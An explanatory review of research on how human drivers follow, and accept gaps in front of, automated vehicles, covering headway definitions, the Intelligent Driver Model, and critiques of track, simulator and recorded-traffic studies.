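# How human drivers follow, and pull out in front of, automated vehicles: the evidence

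## What car-following and gap acceptance are, and how a change in them is measured

In an automated vehicle (AV), software controls the speed and steering. AVs share public roads with human-driven vehicles (HVs). Much research is about how well the software drives. A smaller body of research is about whether drivers in full control of their own cars follow AVs more closely than HVs, pull out in front of AVs more readily, or drive more or less steadily near AVs.

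How human drivers behave around automated vehicles (AVs) matters for road capacity and crashes. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) cites a 2019 analysis of crash records in which the most common collision between human-driven and automated vehicles was a human driver running into the back of a stopped AV.

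Most of the research concerns two ordinary driving behaviors. Car-following is how a driver adjusts speed and distance to the vehicle ahead. Gap acceptance is the decision to enter or cross a stream of traffic in the space between two vehicles.

### Following the car ahead

Suppose a driver is following a car on a single-lane road, with both travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The spacing, from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, is 25.3 m. The time gap is the spacing divided by the follower's speed, here 1.69 s. The time headway is the time between the fronts of the two cars passing the same point. It also counts the time needed to cover the leader's length, so behind a car 4.7 m long it is 2.0 s.

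Papers use "headway" for both the front-to-front and the bumper-to-bumper measurement. Maerivoet and De Moor (2008), in *Traffic Flow Theory*, explain that headway equals gap plus vehicle length, in metres or in seconds, and complain that the field's terms are confusing. Green, in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*, traces the double usage to two professions. Highway engineers time vehicles front to front because the inverse of that time is the flow in a lane, so one car every 2.0 s is 1,800 an hour. Researchers on driver behaviour measure from bumper to bumper because they want the time a driver has to react. In Green's example, a 1.0 s gap at 96 km/h is a 1.17 s headway behind an ordinary car. Behind an articulated lorry 18.3 m long, the same gap would be a headway of nearly 1.7 s.

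Discrepancies of that size could hide the effect under study. Reddy and colleagues cite one analysis of recorded traffic in which drivers kept 2.23 s behind AVs and 2.38 s behind HVs, a difference of 0.15 s. In the example above, the choice of definition changes the figure by twice that amount. Readers also can't always find out which definition a paper used. Biswas, Friswell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 110 studies in *A systematic review of definitions of motor vehicle headways* and found that fewer than half described headway well enough for someone else to reproduce the measurement. They recommend leaving vehicle length out and stating the reference points. The engineering body SAE publishes a recommended practice for the same purpose, *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023).

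Spacing and time gap measure how close the follower is, but not whether the two cars are converging. Researchers measure that with time to collision (TTC), the spacing divided by the closing speed. If the leader slows to 12 m/s while the follower continues at 15 m/s, the closing speed is 3 m/s, and at a spacing of 25.3 m the TTC is 25.3 ÷ 3, or about 8.4 s. A common threshold for a near miss is 1.5 s. TTC is defined only while the follower is faster, so someone who tailgates at 8 m and matches the leader's speed exactly has no TTC. A driver can sit closer behind one leader than another and still have longer times to collision, so a paper can report both shorter gaps and "safer" TTC values behind AVs without contradiction.

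### The Intelligent Driver Model

To compare drivers across different speeds and situations, researchers often fit a formula to each drive and compare the fitted constants. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It gives the follower's acceleration from speed v, spacing s and closing speed Δv:

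acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The term 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ describes acceleration on an empty road, which is strongest from rest and falls to zero as the car reaches the speed its driver wants. The term (s\*/s)² describes braking, where s\* is the spacing the simulated driver wants at that moment and s is the actual spacing. Halving the actual spacing makes the braking four times as strong. Five constants describe the driver.

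| Constant | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀, desired speed | the speed the driver would hold with nobody ahead | 120 km/h |
| T, safe time headway | the extra time gap the driver wants for moving rather than standing | 1.6 s |
| s₀, jam spacing | the distance left to the next bumper in a standing queue | 2 m |
| a, maximum acceleration | the pull-away from rest on an empty road | 0.73 m/s² |
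| b, comfortable braking | the deceleration the driver is content to use | 1.67 m/s² |

Despite its name, T is measured bumper to bumper. The value of a looks low, since it takes a car from rest to 100 km/h in 45 s, but Treiber and colleagues meant it to represent everyday driving, not the engine's limit. The value of b matters most when a driver approaches something slow or stopped. At 15 m/s with a stationary car 100 m ahead, a steady deceleration of 1.1 m/s² would stop the car in time. That is below b, so the simulated driver brakes more gently at first and harder later. At the same speed with only 50 m left, stopping requires 2.25 m/s². That is above b, so the simulated driver brakes harder than strictly necessary to regain control of the situation.

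In steady following, both cars travel at the same speed, so Δv and the acceleration are zero. Setting them to zero and solving for s gives

s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

With v = 15 m/s, v₀ = 30 m/s and s₀ = 2 m, the square root is √0.9375, or 0.968. With T = 1.5 s the spacing is 24.5 ÷ 0.968, about 25.3 m, which is the spacing in the example drive. With T = 1.35 s it is 22.25 ÷ 0.968, about 23.0 m. Reducing T by 0.15 s, the size of the difference in the recorded traffic above, therefore brings the follower 2.3 m closer, roughly half a car's length. At this speed, each 0.1 s change in T changes the spacing by about 1.5 m.

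The same example shows that a fitted T differs from the time gap a stopwatch would measure. The driver with T = 1.5 s keeps an actual time gap of 1.69 s, because the jam spacing and the square root both add to it. A driver with s₀ = 5 m and T = 1.3 s would also keep exactly 25.3 m at 15 m/s, and if the leader never changes speed, no amount of data can separate the two drivers. Reddy and colleagues therefore had their lead vehicle drive stretches at 70, 50 and 30 km/h and make one hard stop. Even so, they caution against taking the constants as literal traits of a person. When they fitted the IDM and a close variant to the same drives, the median desired speeds differed by about 16 km/h, so the fitted desired speed partly reflected errors in the formula.

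The IDM also describes a smoother driver than any real one. Real drivers' speeds fluctuate, and the amount of fluctuation is called volatility. Measures of volatility can rank the same drivers differently. *Extracting useful information from connected vehicle data* (2018) lists six, including the standard deviation of speed, that figure divided by the mean, and a "time-varying" measure, which is the standard deviation of the percentage change from each reading to the next. A car that accelerates evenly from 10 to 20 m/s over 20 seconds has a standard deviation of about 3 m/s, but with one reading a second its time-varying volatility is under 1 per cent. A car whose speed alternates every second between 14.5 and 15.5 m/s has a standard deviation of only 0.5 m/s, but its time-varying volatility is about 7 per cent. The first car is more volatile by standard deviation, although it is driven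 more smoothly. A finding that people drive "less volatile" behind AVs therefore means little unless we know which measure was used and whether the leader's own speed was changing.

### Turning across traffic

A driver turning left across the oncoming lane (in a country that drives on the right) has to wait for a gap in traffic. TU Delft's *Gap acceptance theory and models*, a textbook chapter, describes the decision as a comparison between the gap the driver needs and the gap available, both expressed in either time or distance. Suppose the driver rejects gaps of 3 s and 4.5 s, then turns in a gap of 7 s. The critical gap, the smallest the driver would have accepted, lies somewhere between 4.5 and 7 s, but it can't be observed directly. Researchers estimate it from many such sequences of rejected and accepted gaps.

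*Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) gives rules of thumb for the critical gap of a driver on a side road, which are about 6 s to cross a road and 4 s to merge into it. For left turns, *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a Californian study of 1,573 observations, in which half of the accepted gaps were 6 s or shorter and 15 per cent were 4.1 s or shorter. Some drivers accept a long gap simply because it is the next to arrive, so the median accepted gap is generally longer than the critical gap. Comparing one study's accepted gaps with another's critical gaps would therefore show a difference even if drivers in both behaved the same way.

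A cut-in, a lane change into the space directly ahead of another vehicle, is the same decision made while moving. A driver following an AV reacts to what it is doing, whereas a driver who turns or cuts in ahead of one acts on a guess about what it will do next, particularly whether it will brake.

### Track, simulator and recorded traffic

Researchers gather evidence on these behaviours in three settings, which trade realism against control.

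On a test track or a closed stretch of road, people drive real cars behind or around a vehicle that the experimenters control. The vehicle may be a working AV, an ordinary car that repeats a recorded AV's speeds, or a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, which is made to look automated while a hidden or disguised person drives it. The experimenters can give every participant the same leader, and the danger of a collision is real. However, these studies have few participants, who know they are being studied, and cover few situations. Repeated runs are also important, since *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites high-speed platoon tests in which the same driver behaved quite differently from one run to the next.

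A driving simulator gives the most control. The experimenter can change how the lead car looks without changing how it moves, or make it brake to a halt without hurting anyone. But driving in a simulator lacks real consequences. Green notes that nobody behind honks at a slow participant, and that people tend to drive faster than normal if they ignore the speedometer. Distances can also look shorter. Chen and colleagues cite a review in which people wearing virtual-reality headsets judged distances to be about three-quarters of their modelled length on average, which would make a 25 m spacing look like 19 m.

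Specialists therefore separate absolute validity, where the simulator's numbers match the road's, from relative validity, where the difference between two conditions has the same direction and about the same size as on the road. If drivers misjudge distance equally behind both kinds of leader, this may make both measurements wrong without changing the comparison. One study that Chen and colleagues review found no significant difference between headways in a simulator and on the road, while others found that simulator drivers braked less, reacted later and responded less to closing speed. Simulator drives are also short, about eight to ten minutes per condition in the two studies here, and drivers become less cautious as they go. Reddy and colleagues' participants left about 2 m less jam spacing on their second drive than on their first, whatever they were following. Unless the order of conditions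 is shuffled, a researcher could mistake that change for an effect of automation.

The remaining source of data is ordinary traffic, recorded by the sensors of AVs that companies were already testing. *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 1,000 hours of data that 20 self-driving cars recorded on a fixed route in Palo Alto, California. It includes only pairs of passenger cars that were less than 85 m apart on a straight road, with nothing between them, for more than 16 s. This left 29,449 pairs in which a human driver followed an AV (HV-following-AV) and 42,892 in which a human driver followed another human driver (HV-following-HV). No experiment has nearly as many pairs, and the drivers were not taking part in a study.

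The data have defects because they were collected for another purpose. The recordings are split into scenes of about 25 s, with false zero speeds where the scenes join, so Li and colleagues had to reconstruct the missing motion. They knew the AV's length (4.87 m) but had to estimate every other car's length from sensor readings that changed from moment to moment, and any error in a car's length also affects the calculated spacing. The sensors also do not show who was driving, whether that person noticed the AV, or whether they had cruise control on. Because no experimenter controlled the conditions, the traffic around an AV may differ from the traffic elsewhere.

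### What counts as an effect of automation

The ideal comparison would keep the driver, place, speed and traffic the same and change only whether the other vehicle was automated. Nobody can observe the same moment both ways, but track and simulator studies approximate this comparison by having each person drive in both conditions, in varied order. In recorded traffic, different drivers follow different vehicles, so the analyst has to make the groups comparable afterwards.

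Researchers call a difference that survives such a comparison behavioural adaptation, meaning a change in how people drive caused by a change in the road system. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) applies the term to the adjustments human drivers make when they deal with AVs instead of other human drivers. Average behaviour can also change without adaptation. Drivers keep different distances behind lorries and cars, so if automated lorries replace some of the cars on a motorway, the average gap can shift even though nobody has changed their habits. Chen and colleagues' simulator experiment found such a case.

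An automated vehicle (AV) has at least four properties that could change how people drive around it, including its appearance and its driving style. Roof sensors or a company's livery let drivers recognise an AV, and recognition alone might make some drivers more cautious and others more confident. An AV may also hold the speed limit exactly, keep a constant gap and brake earlier or more smoothly than a person would, and a follower could respond to that without noticing that the car is unusual. Reddy and colleagues separated the effects of appearance and driving style by having each participant meet all four combinations of a car that looked automated or conventional and drove like an AV or a person.

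Reputation is what drivers believe about AVs before they meet one. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises the clearest argument for why it matters, a game-theoretic one by Adam Millard-Ball. In his argument, if everyone knows that an AV always yields, a driver always does best to take the gap in front of it. This works only if drivers recognise the AV, since they cannot exploit a vehicle they take for an ordinary car. The argument also applies more to turning and cutting in than to following, because a follower gains nothing from an AV's willingness to give way.

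The share of automated vehicles on a road, called the penetration rate, could also change how people drive, even behind an HV, if they pick up the habits of surrounding traffic or get used to seeing AVs. An experiment with a single automated leader cannot detect this effect.

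## Following a vehicle that the driver can see is automated

To isolate the effect of recognising an AV, an experimenter has to keep the lead car's driving the same and change only whether the follower knows it is automated. Several experiments with real cars and in simulators have come close to this. They give little reason to think that recognising an AV changes the average driver's following distance. Some researchers argue that this average hides two groups, one that moves closer and one that hangs back, but the evidence for them comes from very few people.

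### Ten drivers, believers and sceptics

In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior following an autonomous vehicle* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), ten drivers each made 14 runs behind an automated vehicle (AV) or a human-driven one. In some tests the lead car held a constant speed between 10 and 60 km/h, in steps of 10, and in others its speed varied between 0 and 60 km/h. The researchers also varied whether the drivers could tell the AV from an ordinary car. They recorded every vehicle's position and speed and compared gaps, headways and fluctuations in speed.

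When the drivers could not tell the cars apart, their following behaviour did not differ significantly between the AV and the HV. When they could, some kept shorter headways behind the AV, some kept longer ones, and the rest followed both cars alike. Zhao and colleagues call these groups AV-believers, AV-sceptics and insensitive drivers, and conclude that the response depends on a driver's trust in the technology rather than on how the AV drives.

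The method does not fully support the labels. Zhao and colleagues sorted the drivers by how they had followed the two cars, using K-means, an algorithm that groups similar data points. A "believer" is therefore someone who followed the AV more closely, and the trust is inferred from the distance. Drivers may have followed closely because they trusted the AV, but they could also have been curious about its sensors. K-means also produces as many groups as the analyst asks for, whether or not the data really fall into groups.

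When ten drivers are split into three groups, at least one group has three or fewer members. The 14 runs show each driver's habits more clearly but don't increase the number of drivers. If recognition had no effect and each driver's difference were equally likely to go in either direction, eight or more of the ten would still differ in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time. So at least nine would have to match before a simple count became convincing.

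The null result for the unrecognisable AV has the same weakness. A paired comparison of ten people has a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift only if the shift is about as large as the standard deviation of the individual differences. If that standard deviation were 0.5 s, ten drivers would be enough to detect a shift of 0.5 s, but detecting a shift of 0.15 s, the difference in the recorded traffic mentioned earlier, would take almost 90. Zhang, Masoud and Masoud also say, in *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, that the limited data from this experiment and another small field test make the findings less robust.

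### An ordinary car dressed up as an AV

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, used a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle to keep the driving constant. The same professional drove a Toyota Prius in every run. For the AV runs, the team put a fake lidar (a laser scanner) on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel so that his hands were harder to see. Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet 3 km road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. After a trial run, each met the Prius three times as an HV and six times as an AV, following it for about a minute per run. Its average speed in the following zone was 52.3 km/h as an HV and 53.4 km/h as an AV.

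Half of the participants kept longer headways behind the apparent AV and half kept shorter ones. Overall there was no significant difference, with a p-value of 0.72. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if recognition had no effect.)

That even split would be expected even if the disguise had no effect. A person's headway varies from run to run, so the average would be a little higher behind the AV for about half the drivers and a little lower for the other half. The split therefore doesn't show that these drivers divide into Zhao and colleagues' sceptics and believers.

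The measurements were coarse as well. The team calculated headways from GPS receivers accurate to about 4 m, which is 0.24 s at 60 km/h. Soni and colleagues suggest that this error and the simple test road may explain why they found no effect on following when earlier studies had. The disguise worked. All the participants said they could tell which version they were meeting, and the same men were willing to pull out into smaller gaps ahead of the apparent AV.

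A simulator study with 40 participants points the same way. In *Effects of marking automated vehicles on human drivers on highways*, Fuest, Feierle and colleagues (2020) reasoned that early AVs would drive as carefully as learners, and that marking them, as Germany tends to do with driving-school cars, might help other drivers. According to Soni and colleagues' summary, explicit marking changed neither the participants' driving nor their subjective ratings.

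One study that did find a difference measured the acceleration drivers chose as well as the gap. Zong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making of drivers following autonomous vehicles*, combined a field test with a questionnaire and built a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. Most drivers made gentler choices behind AVs than behind HVs, both when speeding up and when slowing down. Among the driving habits in the questionnaire, speeding and honking had distinct influences on how people followed AVs. Zong and colleagues recommend helping drivers to recognise AVs, but also hiding the sensors inside the bodywork so that AVs look like other cars. These two recommendations seem incompatible on the same road.

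### Appearance and driving style in a simulator

The most detailed evidence comes from Reddy and colleagues, whose experiment varied a lead car's appearance and driving style independently. The 47 participants drove in a stationary simulator at TU Delft with three screens covering about 180 degrees. Sixteen were aged 25 to 45, sixteen were 45 to 65 and fifteen were over 70. Before driving, they filled in questionnaires about their driving habits and trust in AVs, and the researchers showed them what the AV would look like.

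Each drive began with motorway on-ramps and junctions with traffic lights and ended on a single-lane road, where the participant followed a car for nearly six minutes on average. The two driving styles differed only in the first part. There, AV-style cars kept exactly to the speed limit and left a constant 2 s gap for merging drivers, while human-style cars went slightly over the limit and left gaps of 1, 2 or 3 s. On the final road the lead car followed one of two scripted speed patterns, regardless of its appearance or the driving style used earlier. The lead car's driving therefore does not confound the comparison of appearances. The "driving style" result is less direct, because it shows how people follow after recently meeting cars that drove in that style.

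The researchers fitted the IDM and a variant, the IDM+, to each drive by adjusting the five constants until the simulated spacing matched the recorded spacing as closely as possible. The IDM reduces acceleration both as the car nears its desired speed and to keep its distance, and it adds the two reductions. The IDM+ applies only the larger one. In steady following below the desired speed, the IDM+ spacing is s₀ + vT, without the square root that lengthens it in the IDM. Matching the same spacing therefore takes a larger T in the IDM+, and its median T was 0.5 s higher than the IDM's.

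This left 173 usable drives. The fitted spacing was typically off by roughly 14 m, about a quarter of the average spacing of 56.5 m. At 50 km/h, that average is a time gap of about 4 s, so many participants were too far back for the car ahead to constrain them much.

Regressions then estimated how each constant changed when the lead car looked automated, controlling for the driver's age, gender, driving habits and trust, and for the order of the drives.

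| Constant | Change with AV appearance, IDM | p | Change with AV appearance, IDM+ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam spacing s₀ | −1.34 m | 0.05 | −1.56 m | 0.03 |
| Safe time headway T | −0.06 s | 0.79 | +0.10 s | 0.66 |
| Maximum acceleration a | −0.02 m/s² | 0.83 | −0.09 m/s² | 0.46 |
| Comfortable braking b | +0.23 m/s² | 0.58 | +0.37 m/s² | 0.39 |
| Desired speed v₀ | −6.4 km/h | 0.04 | −1.6 km/h | 0.64 |

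Jam spacing is the only constant that changed significantly in both formulas. Participants stopped about 1.3 to 1.6 m closer to a car that looked automated. The effect is small in moving traffic, since 1.34 m at 15 m/s is less than 0.1 s of time gap. The result is also fragile, because a standard correction for testing five constants would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and none of the changes in the table would meet it.

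The regressions include an extra term for drives in which the car looked automated and the earlier cars had also driven in the AV style. For jam spacing, this term is +1.35 m in the IDM and +1.45 m in the IDM+. If the researchers coded the conditions as 0 or 1, as is usual, the reductions in the table apply to an automated-looking car after a drive among human-style cars. After a drive among AV-style cars, the estimated effect of appearance in the IDM is −1.34 + 1.35 = 0.01 m. The extra term isn't significant either (p = 0.15 and 0.14), so it is unclear whether the effect disappears.

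### The claim about shorter headways

Reddy and colleagues write in their abstract that drivers showed smaller jam spacing and "shorter safe time headways" behind AVs. The regressions support only the smaller jam spacing. The estimated change in safe time headway (T) is close to zero in both formulas, positive in one and negative in the other.

The researchers also compared the four conditions without the regressions, using a Friedman test, which ranks each person's drives against one another. T in the IDM did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.56). T in the IDM+ did (p = 0.005), but the test doesn't show which conditions differ, and no pair differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The test's effect size was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reddy and colleagues describe the differences between the group medians as slight.

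The claim of shorter headways seems to come from the raw medians. Compared with the all-human condition, the median T was 0.45 s shorter when the car looked automated and the AV style had come before, 0.18 s shorter when it only looked automated, and almost unchanged when only the style differed. Later in the paper, Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in T was not statistically significant and leave it for future research to test. Chen and colleagues cite the result but write only that Reddy's team "suggested" it.

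The IDM estimate and its p-value give a rough 95 per cent range for the change in T, from about 0.5 s shorter to 0.4 s longer. A real shift of 0.15 s in either direction fits within that range, so this result doesn't show that recognition has no effect on T.

Differences between drivers were much larger than any effect of the vehicle's appearance. Drivers over 70 left about 4 m more jam spacing than the youngest group, and their T was roughly a second longer.

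### Stress and age in the Oregon State simulator

*Integrating Driving Simulator Experiment Data with a Multi-Agent Connected Automated Vehicles Simulation* (Wang, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator experiment at Oregon State University in which drivers sat in a real car body in front of a wide screen. Of 39 recruits, 36 finished. They followed AVs and HVs at 72 and 105 km/h. In two further scenarios, one with an AV ahead and one with an HV, the lead car braked hard from 89 km/h to a stop. *Evaluation of the human interaction with automated vehicles on highways* reports the same experiment, so the two publications should not count as separate evidence.

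The AV had "Self-Driving" written across its rear, but it also drove without any fluctuation in speed or lane position, while the HV's speed varied randomly by up to 8 km/h either way. Recognition alone therefore may not explain the study's results.

The researchers measured stress with finger sensors that detected changes in sweating. During hard braking, they counted 70 per cent more peaks in the signal per minute behind the HV than behind the AV (p < 0.01). Weak wireless connections spoiled 15 people's recordings, leaving 21. The researchers also counted peaks only briefly, from when the leader began braking until it stopped. If it braked at 6 m/s², that would have taken about four seconds, so a single peak would count as 15 a minute.

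Drivers were less stressed behind the AV but not clearly safer. Ten of the hard-braking events ended in a collision, six with the AV and four with the HV. All six drivers who hit the AV blamed themselves, while two of the four who hit the HV blamed the other car. Wang and colleagues consider these numbers too small to support a conclusion, but worry that a weaker physical response to a braking AV could make rear-end crashes more likely.

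Overall, participants kept 9 per cent less headway behind AVs than behind HVs. Drivers under 34.5 years old kept 18 per cent less, and older drivers kept 2 per cent more. At a headway of 2.5 s, an 18 per cent reduction is 0.45 s, or 9 m at 72 km/h.

These comparisons use the smallest headway that each participant reached in a scenario, which probably made it harder to find shorter headways behind the AV. When an HV's speed varies, the gap behind it occasionally shrinks, which lowers the minimum even if the follower usually keeps the same distance. But a follower may leave extra room because the car ahead is unsteady, and in that case the shorter headways behind the AV had nothing to do with the words on its rear.

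There are other reasons to treat the age result with caution. The researchers chose the boundary of 34.5 after looking at their data. Nobody older than that described themselves as "unconcerned" when following an AV, compared with 38 per cent of the younger participants. A boundary chosen to separate attitudes in a sample tends to exaggerate other differences in that sample. The participants' average age was 27.4, so the older group was probably small.

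Some of the report's figures also conflict. The text gives the shortest average headway, 2.3 s, for drivers behind an HV at 105 km/h, so at that speed people would have followed AVs no more closely than HVs. But the regression table, read in the usual way, shows them following AVs more closely at both speeds. It also shows even the older drivers following AVs more closely, which does not fit the 2 per cent increase.

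### From trust to distance

Most of these researchers favour the explanation that drivers who recognise an AV and trust it feel safe at a shorter distance and so follow more closely, while drivers who distrust AVs leave a longer gap. Each step in this explanation needs its own evidence.

The driver first has to notice that the vehicle ahead is automated. In the Dutch experiments the researchers showed participants pictures of the AV beforehand, and in Oregon it carried a label. Recordings of ordinary traffic do not show who has noticed, so Zhang and colleagues tried to infer it from changes in a follower's headway. If the AV had changed speed shortly before, within a plausible reaction time, they treated the change as normal following. Otherwise they assumed that the driver had just recognised the AV, and they kept only the data after that moment. Where they found no such change, they assumed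 that the driver had known all along, because the AVs looked so distinctive. This method could misjudge when a driver noticed the AV, because a driver might also adjust the gap after glancing at a phone, or before a turn.

Next, the driver has to trust the AV more or less than an ordinary car. Soni and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust after every run and found no difference between the two versions (p = 0.98). A written reassurance about how safely the AV drove raised its average rating only from 7.9 to 8.4. Participants may have trusted it because they could see a person inside. Several said they felt confident because he could take over if something went wrong.

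Finally, trust has to change the distance drivers keep. Reddy and colleagues provide the best test of this, because they measured trust with a questionnaire before anyone drove, so how people followed could not affect the measure. Drivers with more trust in AVs reduced their jam spacing further when the car looked automated, by 1.69 m in the IDM (p = 0.05) and 1.25 m in the IDM+ (p = 0.17). Trust made no difference to the effect of appearance on T in either formula. Drivers with more trust also had harder comfortable braking behind an automated-looking car, by about 1 m/s² in the IDM, but this too fell short of significance (p = 0.06) and was weaker in the IDM+. These results give some support for a link between trust and distance in a standing queue, but none in moving traffic. In Oregon, 38 per cent of participants said that they would rather AVs had a separate lane, but their answer was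 unrelated to how closely they followed.

Trust in AVs wouldn't necessarily make drivers follow them more closely. Someone who thinks highly of AVs may expect them to spot hazards that a person would miss, and so to brake when the driver behind sees no reason to. Such a person has good reason to leave more room, because a follower needs the car ahead to be predictable, and a competent car may not be.

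Soni and colleagues offer a related reason why their participants changed their behaviour ahead of the AV but not behind it. A driver who moves in front of an AV depends on the AV to keep the two cars apart, whereas drivers behind one control the gap themselves.

The following driver's trust may also change during the drive. *Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers* (2022) proposes a mathematical model in which this trust evolves as the two vehicles interact. In this view, an AV loses trust when it behaves in ways the follower doesn't expect, and the paper proposes building the follower's trust into the AV's speed control so that its movements make sense to the driver behind. If that is right, the effects of recognizing an AV and of its driving style can be separated only for a short time, because the label sets the driver's initial expectation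 and the AV's driving then confirms or corrects it. A test that lasts a few minutes behind a scripted car would mostly measure the initial expectation.

### When drivers respond in opposite directions

Suppose ten drivers normally keep a headway of 2.0 s. Behind a recognisable AV, four of them drop to 1.6 s, four increase to 2.4 s and two do not change. The average is still 2.0 s, so the flow in the lane is the same, although eight of the ten have changed their headway by a fifth. If the AV brakes suddenly, the four drivers who follow more closely have 0.4 s less to react, and the extra room left by the other four does not help them.

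The average also depends on who takes part, so two careful studies could disagree because they recruited different people. If the Oregon figures are accurate, drivers would keep about 7 per cent less headway behind AVs on average in a population where 45 per cent of drivers are under 34.5, the share that Wang and colleagues assume for the United States. If only one driver in ten were that young, the average change would be zero.

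Comparing averages is not enough to find drivers who respond in opposite ways. In Chen and colleagues' simulator study, differences between drivers accounted for 52 to 77 per cent of the variance in the main outcomes, so much of the difference between drivers' headways had nothing to do with the experimental conditions. Reddy and colleagues' regressions gave each driver a personal baseline but assumed that, apart from the effect of trust, everyone responded to the AV's appearance in the same way. Such regressions cannot detect sceptics and believers whose responses differ for other reasons.

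The participants' values of T were more alike when the car looked automated and the AV style had come before than in either condition with a conventional-looking car. If believers had followed more closely and sceptics had dropped back from similar starting points, their headways should have spread out. Opposite responses could still narrow the spread if habitual tailgaters backed off while the most cautious drivers came closer, but that would be a different explanation from the one about trust.

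A more convincing test would have each person follow the HV many times as well as the AV. The difference between two sets of a driver's HV runs would show how much their headway varies for no particular reason. Dividing drivers into believers and sceptics would be justified only if the difference between AV and HV runs varied across drivers by more than that, and in the direction that a trust questionnaire had predicted beforehand. Zhao and colleagues' experiment, with 14 runs per driver, came close to this design, but ten drivers were too few to test a prediction about trust.

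## Following a vehicle that drives more smoothly

While the recognition experiments varied only the lead car's appearance, a team at Texas A&M University varied only its movement. Drivers on a test track followed the car without knowing whether it was moving like an AV or like a person, and they drove more steadily when it moved like an AV. Most of that steadiness probably came directly from the car ahead, because even drivers who don't change their habits will drive more steadily behind a steadier car. The evidence that the drivers also changed their habits is much weaker.

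### One track, two ways of driving

Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, ran three cars in a line on a track. The front car repeated the speeds of a lead vehicle from government recordings of traffic on the US-101 motorway. The middle car repeated either what the recorded human follower had done or what an AV would have done behind the same leader. The participant drove the third car and was told only to follow the car ahead along a straight route. Nine drivers did this for five recorded pairs of leader and follower in both conditions, giving 89 usable runs.

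Zhang and Talebpour (2023), in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, give the rule that produced the AV's speeds:

acceleration = 1.0 · (leader's acceleration) + 0.58 · (leader's speed − own speed) + 0.1 · (spacing − reference spacing)

The reference spacing is the largest of a safe braking distance, the distance covered during the system's reaction time, and 2 m. The AV also cannot go faster than its 90 m sensor range allows. The rule has no random element, and its speeds follow the same general pattern as the human driver's but are smoother.

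Rahmati and colleagues describe the middle car as a human-driven vehicle in one condition and the university's automated Chevy Bolt in the other. But Mahdinia, Mohammadnazar and colleagues, who reanalysed the data in *Integration of automated vehicles in mixed traffic* (2021), write that participants followed the AV in both conditions and only its speed profile changed. If that is right, the car looked the same both times, and the comparison isolates the effect of its movement.

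Rahmati and colleagues compared how drivers followed the AV and human profiles, both directly and through a car-following model. They found a statistically significant difference and concluded that drivers felt more comfortable behind the AV. Zhang and colleagues, who studied Lyft's recordings, describe that result as a shorter headway behind the AV, but later analyses of the same runs don't support this. Mahdinia and colleagues found no significant difference in spacing. When Zhang and Talebpour fitted the IDM to 85 of the runs, the average safe time headway T was 1.53 s behind the AV profile and 1.52 s behind the human one.

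That comparison is too imprecise to rule out a small change. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95 per cent range for the difference in T is from about 0.16 s shorter to 0.17 s longer, which includes the 0.15 s difference in the recorded traffic mentioned earlier.

### Steadier speeds at the same distance

The clearest difference was in volatility. According to Reddy and colleagues, Mahdinia's team found that behind the AV profile, speed volatility was on average 18.8 per cent lower (95 per cent margin of error ±6.8 points) and acceleration volatility was 23.5 per cent lower (±5.3 points). The followers also used less fuel and produced fewer emissions.

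Time to collision (TTC) also improved markedly, although spacing did not change. Mahdinia and colleagues attribute this to smaller differences in speed between the two cars. If a smoother leader halves the closing speed, TTC doubles at the same spacing. The improvement means that the cars converged more slowly, but we can infer little from it about how the follower would cope if the AV stopped suddenly.

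These percentages are based on nine drivers, five recordings from one motorway, and one control rule. An AV with different software could be smoother or rougher than this one.

### How an unchanged driver becomes steadier

Suppose the driver from the earlier IDM example is travelling at 15 m/s, 25.3 m behind the leader, and the leader slows to 14 m/s. The driver is now closing on the leader at 1 m/s. In the IDM, a positive closing speed increases the spacing the driver wants, so the actual spacing is too short and the driver brakes, at about 0.4 m/s² with the typical constants. The spacing keeps shrinking until the driver has slowed to the leader's speed, and each metre lost adds about 0.05 m/s² of braking. When the leader speeds up again, the process reverses.

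If the leader had held 15 m/s, the follower would have had no reason to accelerate or brake. The five constants are the same in both cases.

How much of the leader's fluctuation the follower repeats depends on how quickly it comes and goes. For small swings around 15 m/s, the same simulated driver (v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s²) repeats these shares:

| Time between peaks in the leader's speed | Share of the swing that the follower repeats |
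|---|---|
| 5 s | 29% |
| 10 s | 54% |
| 20 s | 84% |
| 40 s | 100% |
| 60 s | 102% |

A quick fluctuation in the leader's speed ends before the follower has changed speed much. The follower fully matches a slow fluctuation and overshoots slightly, because regaining lost spacing requires driving slower than the leader for a while.

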